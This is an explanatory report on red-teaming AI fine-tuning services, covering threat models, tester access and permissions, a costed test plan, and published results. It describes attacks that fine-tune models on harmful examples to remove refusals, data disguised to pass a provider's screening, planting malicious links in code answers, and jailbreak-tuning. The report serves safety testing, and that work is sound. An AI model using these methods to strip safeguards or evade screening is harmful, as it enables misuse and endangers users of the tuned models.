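# External red-teaming of model fine-tuning services: attack classes and limits

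## What fine-tuning services are and why outsiders test them

Fine-tuning is further training of an AI model that has already completed its main training. A fine-tuning service lets customers fine-tune a provider's model. The customer supplies data or a scoring rule, the provider runs the training on its own machines, and the customer then uses the result through the provider's systems. Businesses pay for this to get a house style, a fixed output format or better results on a narrow task. The base model is the provider's model before the customer's training, and the tuned model is the result.

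Providers use safeguards to stop misuse of their models. Some are placed around the model, such as a filter on its answers. Others are trained into it, such as a habit of refusing dangerous requests, and a customer's fine-tuning can weaken or remove these. In external red-teaming of a fine-tuning service, people outside the provider try what a malicious customer would try and measure how far they get. Some work under contract to the provider, and others on their own initiative.

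### How training changes a model

A language model uses billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to compute how probable each possible next word or word fragment is in a given text. Training repeatedly compares these probabilities with the desired output and adjusts the weights to shrink the difference. Fine-tuning repeats this process with a small, specialised dataset, and its effect persists in every later conversation. In retrieval, by contrast, software looks up documents and adds them to the prompt. Microsoft's *AI on Azure* notes that retrieval, unlike fine-tuning, leaves the weights unchanged.

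Many services train a compact add-on to the model instead of changing every weight. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* names low-rank adaptation (LoRA) as its technique. Standard LoRA freezes a large table of weights, W, and trains two thin tables, B and A, so that the tuned model uses W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the "rank" is 16, B and A together hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W. This makes training cheaper and lets a provider store thousands of customers' versions of one model.

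Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example prompts paired with the answers it should give. Microsoft illustrates this with an accurate but sarcastic chatbot. In one example, the prompt is a question about who discovered Antarctica, and the answer names Bellingshausen and Lazarev, then adds a jibe about what schools teach. Training makes each word of that answer more probable given the prompt. With enough such pairs, the model also gives sarcastic answers to questions that weren't in the training file. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of 10 examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100. Microsoft has the same minimum but considers 10 too few to noticeably influence a model's answers. These figures are for useful tasks and may not apply to the loss of refusals.

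Preference fine-tuning trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer in each pair marked as better. For example, a shop might mark a two-sentence reply about a late parcel as better than a rambling apology. The usual algorithm is direct preference optimisation (DPO). According to Microsoft, it learns from these comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one than it was under the base model, and a setting controls how far the tuned model can drift from the base model.

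In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts and a grader instead of example answers. The grader is a program or another AI model that scores the output of the model being trained. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the platform samples several answers to each prompt, the grader scores them, and the platform updates the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* gives the example of an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must put operation signs between the digits 1 to 9 to make 100, and a grader can check any proposed solution mechanically. OpenAI warns that the method cannot help a model that never succeeds at the task, because there is then no good answer to reinforce. Much of the customer's intent is in the grader rather than the data file, so a reviewer who reads only the prompts may not learn what the job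 rewards.

### From upload to deployed model

A provider first decides who may train which model. Microsoft, for instance, offers reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 by invitation only. It also lets ordinary users in a customer's organisation run training jobs, but requires the owner role (or an equivalent custom role) to deploy the tuned model.

The customer then uploads a file. The automatic checks Microsoft describes at this point cover format and size, not content. Data screening, the provider's check of training data before a job runs, can come later. OpenAI begins screening reinforcement data when the customer starts a job, and it screens both the training and test files. A file that has passed can be reused without delay.

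While the job runs, the provider can watch its progress and stop it. The service also saves a checkpoint, a complete working version of the model, after each pass through the data. OpenAI and Microsoft both keep the last three. Because each one is usable, a tester should find out whether the provider's safety checks cover all of them or only the last. Microsoft lets customers pause a job on an OpenAI model, and it runs safety evaluations before releasing the paused checkpoint for deployment. It also automatically pauses reinforcement fine-tuning jobs once they have cost $5,000, but this is a billing limit and does not apply again if the customer resumes the job.

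The provider then runs a post-training evaluation, a safety test of the tuned model before the customer may use it. OpenAI scores the tuned model in 13 categories of harm and blocks deployment if too many answers in any category fail. Once a model passes and is deployed, the provider can filter prompts and answers, keep logs, and suspend the model or the account. Both companies also let a customer use a tuned model as the starting point for another job, so a check applied to each job separately can miss a change that builds up over several jobs.

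### Why further training can undo refusals

A model fresh from its main training on large amounts of text will continue almost anything, including a request for dangerous instructions. Developers respond with refusal training, in which they show the model harmful requests paired with refusals and reward declining over complying. They use the same families of methods that they sell to customers. This training again changes the model's probabilities, so that after a dangerous request, the opening words of a refusal become much more likely than the opening words of an answer. Much of the knowledge needed to answer usually stays in the weights.

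The same weights carry the model's refusals, its grammar and facts, and the customer's new behaviour, so an update made for the customer's purpose can change all of them. Ordinary fine-tuning counts only errors on the customer's data. If that data contains no refusals, little in the training preserves them, and if it contains compliance with harmful requests, the training directly weakens them. LoRA leaves the provider's stored copy of the original table W unchanged, but the tuned model answers with W + BA, and the small addition BA can still be enough to turn a refusal into an answer.

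Researchers showed in 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken the refusal behaviour of hosted commercial models. How much of that behaviour survives a given job depends on the data, the amount of training and the base model, and the only way to find out is to measure it. Filters run outside the model's weights, so the customer's training doesn't change them. They can still catch a harmful answer from a model that no longer refuses, provided they classify it as harmful.

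### Prompting, hosted fine-tuning and downloadable weights

Fine-tuning services give users more access to a model than prompting does, but less than downloading its weights. Someone who can only prompt a model can try to talk it out of its refusals, but the weights don't change and the next conversation starts afresh. Downloading the weights lets someone retrain the model in any way and run it without filters.

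| Access | What the user can change | What the provider can see | What the provider can revoke |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | The input only | Prompts and answers | The account |
| Hosted fine-tuning | The weights, within the models, methods and settings on offer | Training data, graders, the tuned model, and later prompts and answers | The job, the tuned model and the account |
| Downloadable weights | The weights and everything around them | Nothing after the download | In practice nothing, though a licence may still forbid some uses |

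The third column gives an upper limit, because contracts on data privacy may restrict what a provider stores or reads, and a provider with many customers will leave most of the reading to automated systems. Even so, hosting gives the provider several chances to notice an attack and a way to end it, though how well it uses them has to be tested.

There are good reasons for outsiders, and not only the provider, to test a fine-tuning service. The provider chooses the questions for its post-training evaluation in advance, while an attacker chooses both the training data and the later prompts. Tuned behaviour can also depend on context. Microsoft tells customers to use the same system message (the standing instructions at the head of a conversation) in deployment as in training, because the model may otherwise not perform as expected. A harmful behaviour could likewise stay hidden in a standard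 test and appear under the attacker's own instructions. OpenAI advises customers to run their own evaluations in addition to its checks. An outsider starts where an attacker would, with a customer account and no knowledge of the defences, and has less reason than the provider to hope for a good result. Business customers and regulators deciding whether to rely on a service also need evidence that does not come from its provider.

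### The market in December 2026

Much of the early research targeted OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which the company is now phasing out. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job have been unable to start one since May 7, 2026. On July 2, OpenAI extended this restriction to organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. Remaining active customers can create jobs until January 6, 2027. Existing tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models.

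OpenAI gives no reason for the withdrawal in its timetable or in the passages of its email that a customer quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. The customer suggests that the company wants to save money, but this is a guess. These documents contain no evidence that the withdrawal is a response to safety research.

The fine-tuning platform had already fallen behind OpenAI's newest models. OpenAI listed only GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano for supervised fine-tuning, and only the reasoning model o4-mini for reinforcement fine-tuning. All four date from April 2025. OpenAI then scheduled GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini, along with their tuned versions, for shutdown on October 23, 2026, which would leave only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. A red team that tests this service is therefore testing old models, and what those models know and can do limits the harm it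 can demonstrate.

Customers can still tune OpenAI models through Microsoft's Foundry platform. In February 2026 Microsoft extended training on two older models for current customers, as its employee davevoutila (2026) announced in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*. In May, Microsoft's list of tunable models also included the GPT-4.1 family for supervised and preference fine-tuning, o4-mini for reinforcement fine-tuning, and some models with publicly downloadable weights, such as Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Microsoft still documented all three training methods at the end of October.

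Microsoft is also giving customers more control over training. In November, Brady (2026) announced a public preview of Programmed Training in *What's new in Microsoft Foundry*. The customer writes the training loop and Microsoft runs the processors. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, had released a similar service, Tinker, in October 2025. Tinker's customers write their own training code, the company runs the heavy computation on open-weight models, and customers can download the weights they have trained. These services fit the table above less neatly. A provider that accepts one data file and one of three standard methods knows in advance what it has to inspect, whereas custom training code can combine data, rewards and updates in ways that a check on a single file was not designed to cover. The provider also cannot revoke trained weights once a customer has downloaded them.

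Amazon offers fine-tuning through two services, Bedrock and SageMaker. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists models from Amazon's own Nova family. AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists Nova 2 Lite, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3 32B, and the grader is either the customer's own code or another AI model. Amazon added 12 open-weight models to SageMaker, its broader machine-learning platform, in March 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026). They range from a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion weights to gpt-oss-120b, and all three training methods are available. In 2025, Google was offering supervised tuning of its closed Gemini models on its Vertex AI cloud platform.

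The value of testing a fine-tuning service depends on whether the model is open or closed. An attacker who wants a version of Llama or Qwen without refusals can download the weights and train them privately, so a provider's checks on hosted tuning of those models mainly deny the attacker convenience and computing power. Ordinary customers can change the weights of closed models such as GPT-4.1, Nova or Gemini only through the hosted service, so a failure in its checks lets an attacker do something they otherwise couldn't.

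OpenAI's withdrawal also limits what independent testers can do. An organisation that has never tuned a model with OpenAI now needs the company's cooperation to start, and from January 6 existing customers will be able to test only the tuned models they already have. Microsoft still allows training on some of the same base models, but results there depend on Microsoft's checks as well as the model, so they do not show how OpenAI's own service would have responded.

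## Setting the scope: attacker, access and permission

"Is this service safe?" is too broad a question to test. A tester can split it into three:

1. Do the provider's checks stop the job, or keep the customer from using the tuned model?
2. Does the tuned model comply with harmful requests?
3. What harm could its answers enable?

A tester needs separate evidence that a file passes data screening, that the tuned model complies with harmful requests, and that its answers are accurate. If screening rejects the file, the tester learns nothing about how the model would have behaved after training on it. If the job goes through and the tuned model still refuses, the service has accepted a bad file but has not released a dangerous model. A small model might comply with every request for weapons instructions but get the chemistry wrong.

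*What is Red Teaming?*, a set of case studies from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how Anthropic assessed potential harm in 2023. Anthropic and outside experts first identified the barriers facing someone who wants to cause harm, then wrote tasks to test whether a model can help overcome them. A single alarming answer was not enough, because an attacker needs precise and reliable help with many tasks.

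The tester also needs to know which safeguard acted. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) points out that outsiders struggle to tell whether a filter caught a prompt, the model declined or the interface cut the answer short. Fine-tuning adds more stages where a request can fail, from data screening to deployment. The test log should record the last stage each job reached and the exact wording of any error.

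### Describing the attacker

A threat model describes the attacker a test is meant to imitate. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) suggests starting each area of testing with the question "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?"

*Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2023) considers several possible attackers of fine-tuning services. A malicious customer may want a model that helps with their own crimes. Another may want to harm the people who later use the model, for example with a chatbot that spreads misinformation or a coding assistant that inserts malicious links. The attacker may also be someone who poisons the data an honest customer trains on. *GPT-4o Guardrails Gone* (2024) orders similar cases by how much control the attacker has over the training data, down to the case where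 there is no attacker and the dataset was assembled carelessly.

The attacker's goal determines what to measure. If the customer wants the model's help with a crime, the tester sends harmful requests and counts how many the tuned model answers. If the attack targets the model's users, the tester has to send ordinary requests and look for the planted behaviour, since the model's refusals may be intact. If the harmful data came from a third party, identity checks on the customer don't help, because the customer is not the attacker. Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Jailbreak-Tuning* that customers planning very different crimes will all want a model that refuses nothing. This makes a broad test of refusals a sensible default, but it does not cover attacks on the model's users.

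The other choices concern the attacker's resources. If an attack works for a tester with $200, one account and the public documentation, anyone better equipped can do it too, but a failed attempt is evidence only about attackers with no more money, skill or information than the tester had.

A larger budget mostly allows more attempts, so five rejected jobs are weak evidence about an attacker who can afford a hundred. Skill matters because a tester who reruns a published attack learns whether the provider has dealt with that attack, not whether it could stop someone who designs a new one. Results are harder to interpret when the tester knows the provider's checks. If the provider has explained its screening, a success shows what an insider or a very patient attacker could do, and may overstate the immediate danger. A failure by an informed tester is much stronger evidence that the screening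 works than a failure by someone who had to guess.

A ban stops an attacker who has a single account, but one with ten can learn from each ban and carry on. Testers can rarely imitate the second attacker without the provider's agreement. Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use*, which govern its Tinker service, forbid customers to hide their identity, and Longpre and colleagues report that researchers who lost accounts found their credit cards and email addresses banned. Testing repeated attempts therefore requires extra accounts that the provider has approved. Without them, testers should state in their report that they tested an attacker with one account.

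Testers should write all of this down before they submit the first fine-tuning job. Otherwise it is tempting to decide, after seeing the results, that the attack that worked was the realistic one.

### Four ways to get access

An ordinary customer account gives access to the deployed service. Ahmad and colleagues note that only a deployed system fully represents the safety measures in production, including enforcement against misuse. But the findings come after the public has access. The tester sees job statuses, error messages and the tuned model's answers, but not the reasons for a rejection.

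OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with their tuned versions, on January 14, 2027, eight days after it stops accepting new fine-tuning jobs. Testers will have little time to measure models trained just before the cutoff, and after the shutdown they won't be able to reproduce results from any of these models on OpenAI's standard service.

A provider can also arrange early access to a model it has not yet released. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited safety researchers to apply by January 10, 2025 for access they could use to build evaluations or demonstrate dangerous capabilities. The invitation does not mention fine-tuning. Early findings can change a release, but the tested system may differ from the public one. In Anthropic's 2023 biosecurity work, for instance, the experts used a special interface without the public service's monitoring and enforcement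 tools, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Such access is suited to testing what harm a model could do, but it cannot show whether the provider's checks would have stopped a real customer.

Early access also gives testers a head start in their own research or business, and so a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that this head start is a problem. Some applicants never hear back, and Longpre and colleagues describe a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees helps people get into its programmes.

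Paid commissions can offer the deepest access. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) mentions access to models with fewer safeguards, models that answer any request, and in some cases the model's written reasoning. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and payment never depends on the results. In return, the assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and accuracy.

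The contract excerpts that OpenAI released with this account differ on publication. One requires written approval before anything is published. Another exempts non-commercial research from confidentiality if the results come from a version of the technology that is already public. A tester of a live fine-tuning service should ask for the second wording, since it would let them publish an unwelcome result without the company's consent.

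A commission can also exclude hands-on testing. When OpenAI deliberately trained its open-weight gpt-oss models to behave dangerously, it asked outsiders to review its methods and results instead of repeating the work, saying that few organisations have the necessary infrastructure. The reviewers' comments changed the final training process. But because they were only checking OpenAI's experiment, they could not discover what a different experiment would have found.

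Research grants pay for projects that researchers propose themselves. In August 2026, Thinking Machines Lab offered grants of up to $50,000 in Tinker credits for safety research on open-weight models. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* lists topics including safeguards that survive adversarial fine-tuning and estimates of the greatest risk a model could pose after release. Applications closed on September 25. According to *Safety Research Grants*, the company judges proposals partly on whether their metrics measure what they claim to, and works with recipients for up to six months, with scheduled check-ins.

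Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* claims no ownership of the research, but it requires recipients to get the company's written approval before they publish anything that uses its materials or refers to it. This requirement probably covers most work done on Tinker. The company also has no duty to keep proposals or results confidential, so an application should not contain the details of a working attack. The grants are well suited to studying whether tuned models comply and what harm they could do, but less useful for finding out whether a closed service would have stopped the fine-tuning job.

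| Route | What the tester can see | Who controls publication | Independence lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary account | The public service and its enforcement, but not the reasons for decisions | The tester, within the terms of service | Little, though the provider can close the account |
| Early access | An unreleased model, sometimes with different safeguards from the public version | Usually the provider, at least until release | The provider picks the testers and the timing |
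| Paid commission | Whatever the contract grants, up to models without refusals | The provider, through review and approval | The provider pays, and usually sets the first priorities |
| Research grant (Tinker) | Open-weight models and the tester's own training runs | The funder, for work that uses its materials or refers to it | The funder chooses the projects |

No single route is enough to answer all three questions well. A sensible combination is to test the checks from an ordinary account, then study the harm through arranged access to a model without refusals.

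### How OpenAI organises outside testers

Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI sets up outside red teaming, starting with defining a threat model and choosing people. Internal teams usually set the first priorities because they know the model and have seen early results, and the outside experts then narrow or widen them. For GPT-4, OpenAI recruited 41 researchers and professionals in fields such as chemistry, cybersecurity, law and education. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it looked more for experience with misinformation and bias. OpenAI also considers languages, location and other personal background.

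OpenAI next decides which version of the model the testers will use. They can test a version without safeguards to find out what the model can do, or a later one to check whether the safeguards work. Their instructions may cover the model's known abilities, its existing safeguards, the priority risks and how to record results. Testers can try what they like in exploratory projects, while structured projects have topics and threat models fixed in advance.

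The interface also affects what testers find. Direct access through code lets them send thousands of automated prompts, the consumer product shows them what ordinary users would see, and a dedicated feedback platform can display several answers side by side. Testers typically record each prompt with its answer, a category, a risk rating and the reasons for that rating. OpenAI then compares the findings with its policies and turns some of the findings into automated tests for later models.

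The procedure suits people who write prompts. For a fine-tuning test, the instructions must also specify which training methods and settings are in scope. The records must identify the exact data file, base model, settings and checkpoint behind each answer so that others can reproduce the result. A commissioned tester should also ask early whether fine-tuning is in scope at all, since the provider's own staff draw up the first list of priorities.

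### Permission to test

Deliberately removing a model's safeguards usually breaks the provider's rules. Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of seven AI companies in 2024 and found that terms of service generally prohibited this kind of testing without distinguishing researchers from criminals. They knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They also found that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax, so a tester may break the rules for months and then suddenly lose access.

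Even a research grant may not give the recipient all the permission they need. Thinking Machines Lab invites research on adversarial fine-tuning, but its grant terms leave in force the ordinary service terms, which prohibit using Tinker for "benchmarking or competitive analysis". The company's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* also restricts attempts to circumvent, disable or remove a model's safeguards unless the company has agreed otherwise in writing. The grant terms include no promise not to sue, and they require the recipient to cover the company's losses from claims over the research. The company presumably does not intend to punish people for work it has funded, but a recipient should still get a written exception that names the models and the planned experiments.

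Longpre and colleagues propose two commitments to replace such case-by-case arrangements. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its disclosure rules, and it waives any contract terms that would forbid their work. Under a technical safe harbour, it also tries not to suspend their accounts, and if it does suspend one, it offers an appeal and reinstatement.

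Legal protection for researchers would depend on their conduct, which a court can examine afterwards, so a criminal who causes harm would gain nothing by posing as a researcher. This works less well for account suspensions, because the provider has to act before anyone has examined the conduct. The proposal therefore recommends that universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers beforehand, but it concedes that a company could still choose only a few partners and leave out its critics. Companies also cannot waive criminal law, and some kinds of content are illegal to generate whatever the purpose.

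OpenAI widened its safe harbour to include academic research on model safety after seeing a draft of the proposal, though exactly what it covered remained unclear. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs vulnerability-reporting programmes for other firms, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). It covers attempts to bypass a model's safety measures, but each firm has to adopt it, and HackerOne notes that adoption does not widen the list of systems open to testing. A tester therefore has to check that the provider has adopted it and that the fine-tuning service is on the list.

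Bounty programmes also authorise only certain kinds of testing. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty that excludes jailbreaks but includes ways of evading account suspensions (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI can also consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix. A fine-tuned model that no longer refuses harmful requests might qualify on that basis, but testers would be unwise to assume so before starting.

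### Handling the data and the models

A successful red team ends up with harmful training files, a model that follows dangerous instructions, and that model's answers. Ahmad and colleagues call for strict control of access to such material. In practice, this means encrypting it, letting only a few people open it, and logging who does. Training data should contain no more hazardous information than the test requires. Testers can measure a model's willingness to comply just as well with requests whose answers are already easy to find, and cleared specialists should run the few tests that need dangerous answers. Reading this material can also harm the testers, so Ahmad and colleagues recommend informed consent, fair pay and mental health support.

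The plan should set a deletion date for every uploaded file, tuned model and saved checkpoint. Testers should not delete everything immediately, because the provider may need the tuned model to confirm the finding and test a fix. Until the model is deleted, only the people running the test should be able to query it. If the service lets customers download weights, as Tinker does for some models, the tester is responsible for every copy.

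Testers also risk losing their records. Thinking Machines Lab promises reasonable efforts to keep a customer's content available for 30 days after an ordinary termination, but not if it terminates the agreement because the customer broke the rules. A tester should therefore copy logs and results out of the service after every job.

### A worked test plan

A team that tries 4 classes of attack on 3 models, and runs each combination 3 times, needs 36 fine-tuning jobs. Murphy and colleagues paid an average of about $50 per job on closed models, so at that rate the training would cost about $1,800.

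This plan lacks a comparison. Harmless data can also weaken refusals, so a tuned model's compliance does not by itself show that the harmful data was responsible. The team should test the three base models before any training, which requires no fine-tuning jobs, and also tune each one on harmless data three times.

| Runs | Jobs | Cost at $50 each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks: 4 classes × 3 models × 3 repeats | 36 | $1,800 |
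| Harmless controls: 3 models × 3 repeats | 9 | $450 |
| Total | 45 | $2,250 |

Murphy and colleagues' jobs took 1.5 to 4 hours each, so running 45 in sequence would take between 68 and 180 hours. The attacks can share nine controls only if they all use the same training method, settings and amount of data. Otherwise each attack needs its own controls, which raises the total to 72 jobs and $3,600. The controls also show whether the provider blocks harmless jobs. Without them, a service that rejected every job would appear secure.

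One successful attack is enough to show that the provider's checks can fail to stop a job, but showing that they work takes far more attempts. Suppose the provider blocks all three repeats of an attack on one model. Checks that let through 63% of such jobs would still produce this result about one time in twenty (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). Even if the provider blocks all 36 attacks, it remains plausible by the same standard that the checks let through up to about 8% of such jobs.

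That calculation also assumes the jobs are independent, which they may not be. Three copies of one file sent to the same automatic filter amount to a single test, so each repeat should use a fresh sample of data. A provider that has flagged the account may also reject every later job. The team should therefore finish one full round of attacks and controls, in random order, before starting the next. If a ban ends the test early, the completed jobs still allow a fair comparison.

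The plan is better at measuring whether the tuned models comply. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully. If this rate typically varies by 5 percentage points between repeats, the difference between three attack runs and three control runs has a margin of error of about 11 points. Three runs of each are then enough to detect a rise from 5% to 70%, but not to tell whether an attack that scores 48% is really better than one that scores 40%.

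More test requests help only up to a point. Three models' answers to the same 200 requests are not 600 independent results, because some requests are more likely to get an answer than others. Murphy and colleagues account for this by treating all answers to the same request as related when they calculate margins of error.

If the three models come from three different providers, the team cannot tell a weak model from weak checks. If they all come from one provider, the results may not apply to any other. And if the team tries only one group of settings per attack, a failure may only mean that the settings were badly chosen.

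None of these jobs can measure how much harm the answers would enable. Measuring that requires specialists who can judge whether the answers are correct and would help someone who could not otherwise succeed. Anthropic's 2023 biosecurity project used more than 150 hours of expert time. At an illustrative $200 an hour, 150 hours would cost $30,000, about 13 times the plan's entire training bill.

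## Attacks that train the model to comply with harmful requests

The most direct attack on a fine-tuning service is the harmful-data attack. The customer runs an ordinary supervised fine-tuning job on a file that pairs requests the base model would refuse with answers that comply. An honest customer's job uses the same training method, so only the content of the file distinguishes the two. If the attack works, the tuned model complies with the requests in the file and with many others.

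### How compliant examples remove refusals

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the weights to lower a quantity called the loss. For a prompt x and a target answer made up of tokens (words or word fragments) y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is the negative log-probability of the answer:

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here θ is the model's weights, and p_θ is the probability the model gives to each token of the target answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. With natural logarithms, a token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.001 adds about 6.9.

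Training on compliant answers weakens refusals, even though the formula contains no term for them, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must sum to 1. Making a compliant opening more likely leaves less probability for a refusal. For example, a model might start its reply to a dangerous request with "I" (as in "I can't help with that") 95% of the time and with "Here" 0.1% of the time. If the target answer starts with "Here", the training step pushes the model's score for "Here" up with a strength of 1 − 0.001 = 0.999 and its score for "I" down with a strength of 0.95. Fifty tokens later, the preceding text may already give the next target token a probability of 0.8, so the upward push is only 0.2. Most of the push therefore falls on the opening, where the model either refuses or complies.

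In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open-weight model from Meta, on 100 harmful examples. They found that the loss and the resulting updates were largest for the first few tokens. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates to the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

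Refusals gave way this quickly because they depended heavily on the first few words of the reply. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its replies to harmful test requests with one of two stock phrases. The version of Llama-2 without refusal training answered 68.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers forced its replies to begin with a refusal phrase, the most effective phrase cut that rate to 2.1%. So a developer can make a model look safe by changing little more than its opening words. When the researchers compared models before and after refusal training, the probabilities they assigned to words differed mostly at the start of the reply.

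The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest given that opening. If refusal training cuts the first probability from 0.5 to 0.0001 and leaves the second unchanged, the model will almost never give the answer, but an attacker only has to restore the probability of the opening.

Qi and colleagues tested this explanation by penalising changes to the first five tokens much more heavily than to later ones. With this penalty, fine-tuning on the same kind of harmful data had an attack success rate of 4.6% instead of 88.9% on Llama-2, and 1.9% instead of 81.6% on Google's Gemma. This is good evidence that the opening tokens matter, but they don't explain everything. The team also trained a version of Llama-2 to go back to refusing after a harmful start. Given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, this version replied harmfully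 2.8% of the time, compared with 42.1% for the original. Harmful fine-tuning could still break it, though with lower success rates in several cases.

Newer methods of refusal training can affect later parts of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training, averaged over three models. Testers should therefore not assume that a recent model will stop refusing after six updates. But experience with Llama-2 suggests that strengthening refusals later in the answer won't, alone, stop a harmful-data attack.

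The attack also needs little data because it does not have to teach the model any chemistry or programming. Ten short answers cannot contain instructions for hundreds of unrelated harmful requests, so if the tuned model can answer those too, the knowledge was already in the base model. The base model's knowledge therefore limits how dangerous the attack can be. The tuned model may even keep its ability to recognise harmful requests. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) cites evidence that a model can still represent safety-related information internally while it writes a harmful answer. On this view, the training removes the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it.

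### The first attacks on hosted models

OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo to customers in 2023, and researchers soon showed that a little fine-tuning could undo the model's refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, 2023) fine-tuned the model on sets of 10, 50 and 100 harmful examples, with five passes through each set. They then sent the tuned models 330 harmful requests that were not in the training data, drawn from 11 categories that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated each answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the researchers measured the share that received a 5.

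Ten examples raised that share from 1.8% to 88.8%, at a cost of less than $0.20, and 100 examples raised it only slightly further, to 91.8%. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, which the team attacked on its own machines, 10 examples raised the share from 0.3% to 50.0%, and 50 examples raised it to 80.3%. The tests used the same system message before and after fine-tuning, so the message cannot account for the rise.

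As far as the researchers could tell, none of their jobs triggered OpenAI's data screening. They told OpenAI about the results before publication and noted that the company might add protections that were not in place during the experiments.

In November 2023, *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* extended the attack to GPT-4. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common method of refusal training.) With 340 examples, the attack succeeded up to 95% of the time. A weaker model could write the example answers, which again suggests that the training made GPT-4 willing to share knowledge it already had. The tuned model also scored about as well as the original on ordinary benchmarks.

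By the time Pelrine and colleagues published their tests of GPT-4 in December, OpenAI's screening was blocking that dataset. It also rejected the researchers' own sets of 10 and 100 openly harmful question-and-answer pairs for GPT-4, but accepted the same sets for GPT-3.5.

| Study | Model | Harmful examples | Most harmful rating, before | Most harmful rating, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
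| Qi and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| Qi and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 | 1.8% | 91.8% |
| Qi and colleagues, 2023 | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 10 | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| Qi and colleagues, 2023 | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100 | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Pelrine and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 10 | 63.7% | 89.6% |
| Pelrine and colleagues | GPT-4 | 10 or 100 | 0.8% | Screening rejected the job |

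The two compliance rates for GPT-3.5 before tuning, 1.8% and 63.7%, come from different tests. Pelrine and colleagues used a different set of requests and added the beginning of a compliant answer to each one, which often made GPT-3.5 comply without any tuning. Their attack therefore raised the rate much less than the earlier one did, although the tuned models ended up at almost the same level. An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without the untuned model's rate on the same prompts.

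Their paper's summary states that as few as 15 harmful examples can remove core safeguards from GPT-4. Those examples were hostile, conspiratorial answers to questions about the politician Hillary Clinton, which the testers had disguised to get past screening. They did not make GPT-4 answer dangerous requests in general. On 20 new questions about Clinton, the model's share of negative answers rose from 5% before tuning to 30% with 15 examples and 100% with 30. The rise from one negative answer to six with 15 examples could partly be luck, but the result with 30 could not. The GPT-4 models in this study that did answer most dangerous requests had been trained on harmless data.

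The same team changed GPT-4's behaviour in two other narrow ways. After training on 10 real email addresses, the model gave correct addresses for 10 of 20 AI researchers who were not in the training data, though only two of those would have been hard to guess. After training on 35 coding answers that contained a planted web address, it inserted that address in three of four manual tests. These samples are too small to give reliable rates, but they show that a customer can train a model to behave in a specific harmful way that a general test of refusals would probably miss.

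### Jailbreak-tuning

In 2025, Murphy and colleagues at FAR.AI, the non-profit research institute where Pelrine and colleagues also worked, re-examined how much damage an attacker can do when the service screens its data. Their method, jailbreak-tuning, uses a jailbreak, which is a prompt written to stop a model from refusing. The attacker adds the same jailbreak to every harmful request in the training file and uses it again when querying the tuned model. The model learns to comply with requests that contain that particular jailbreak.

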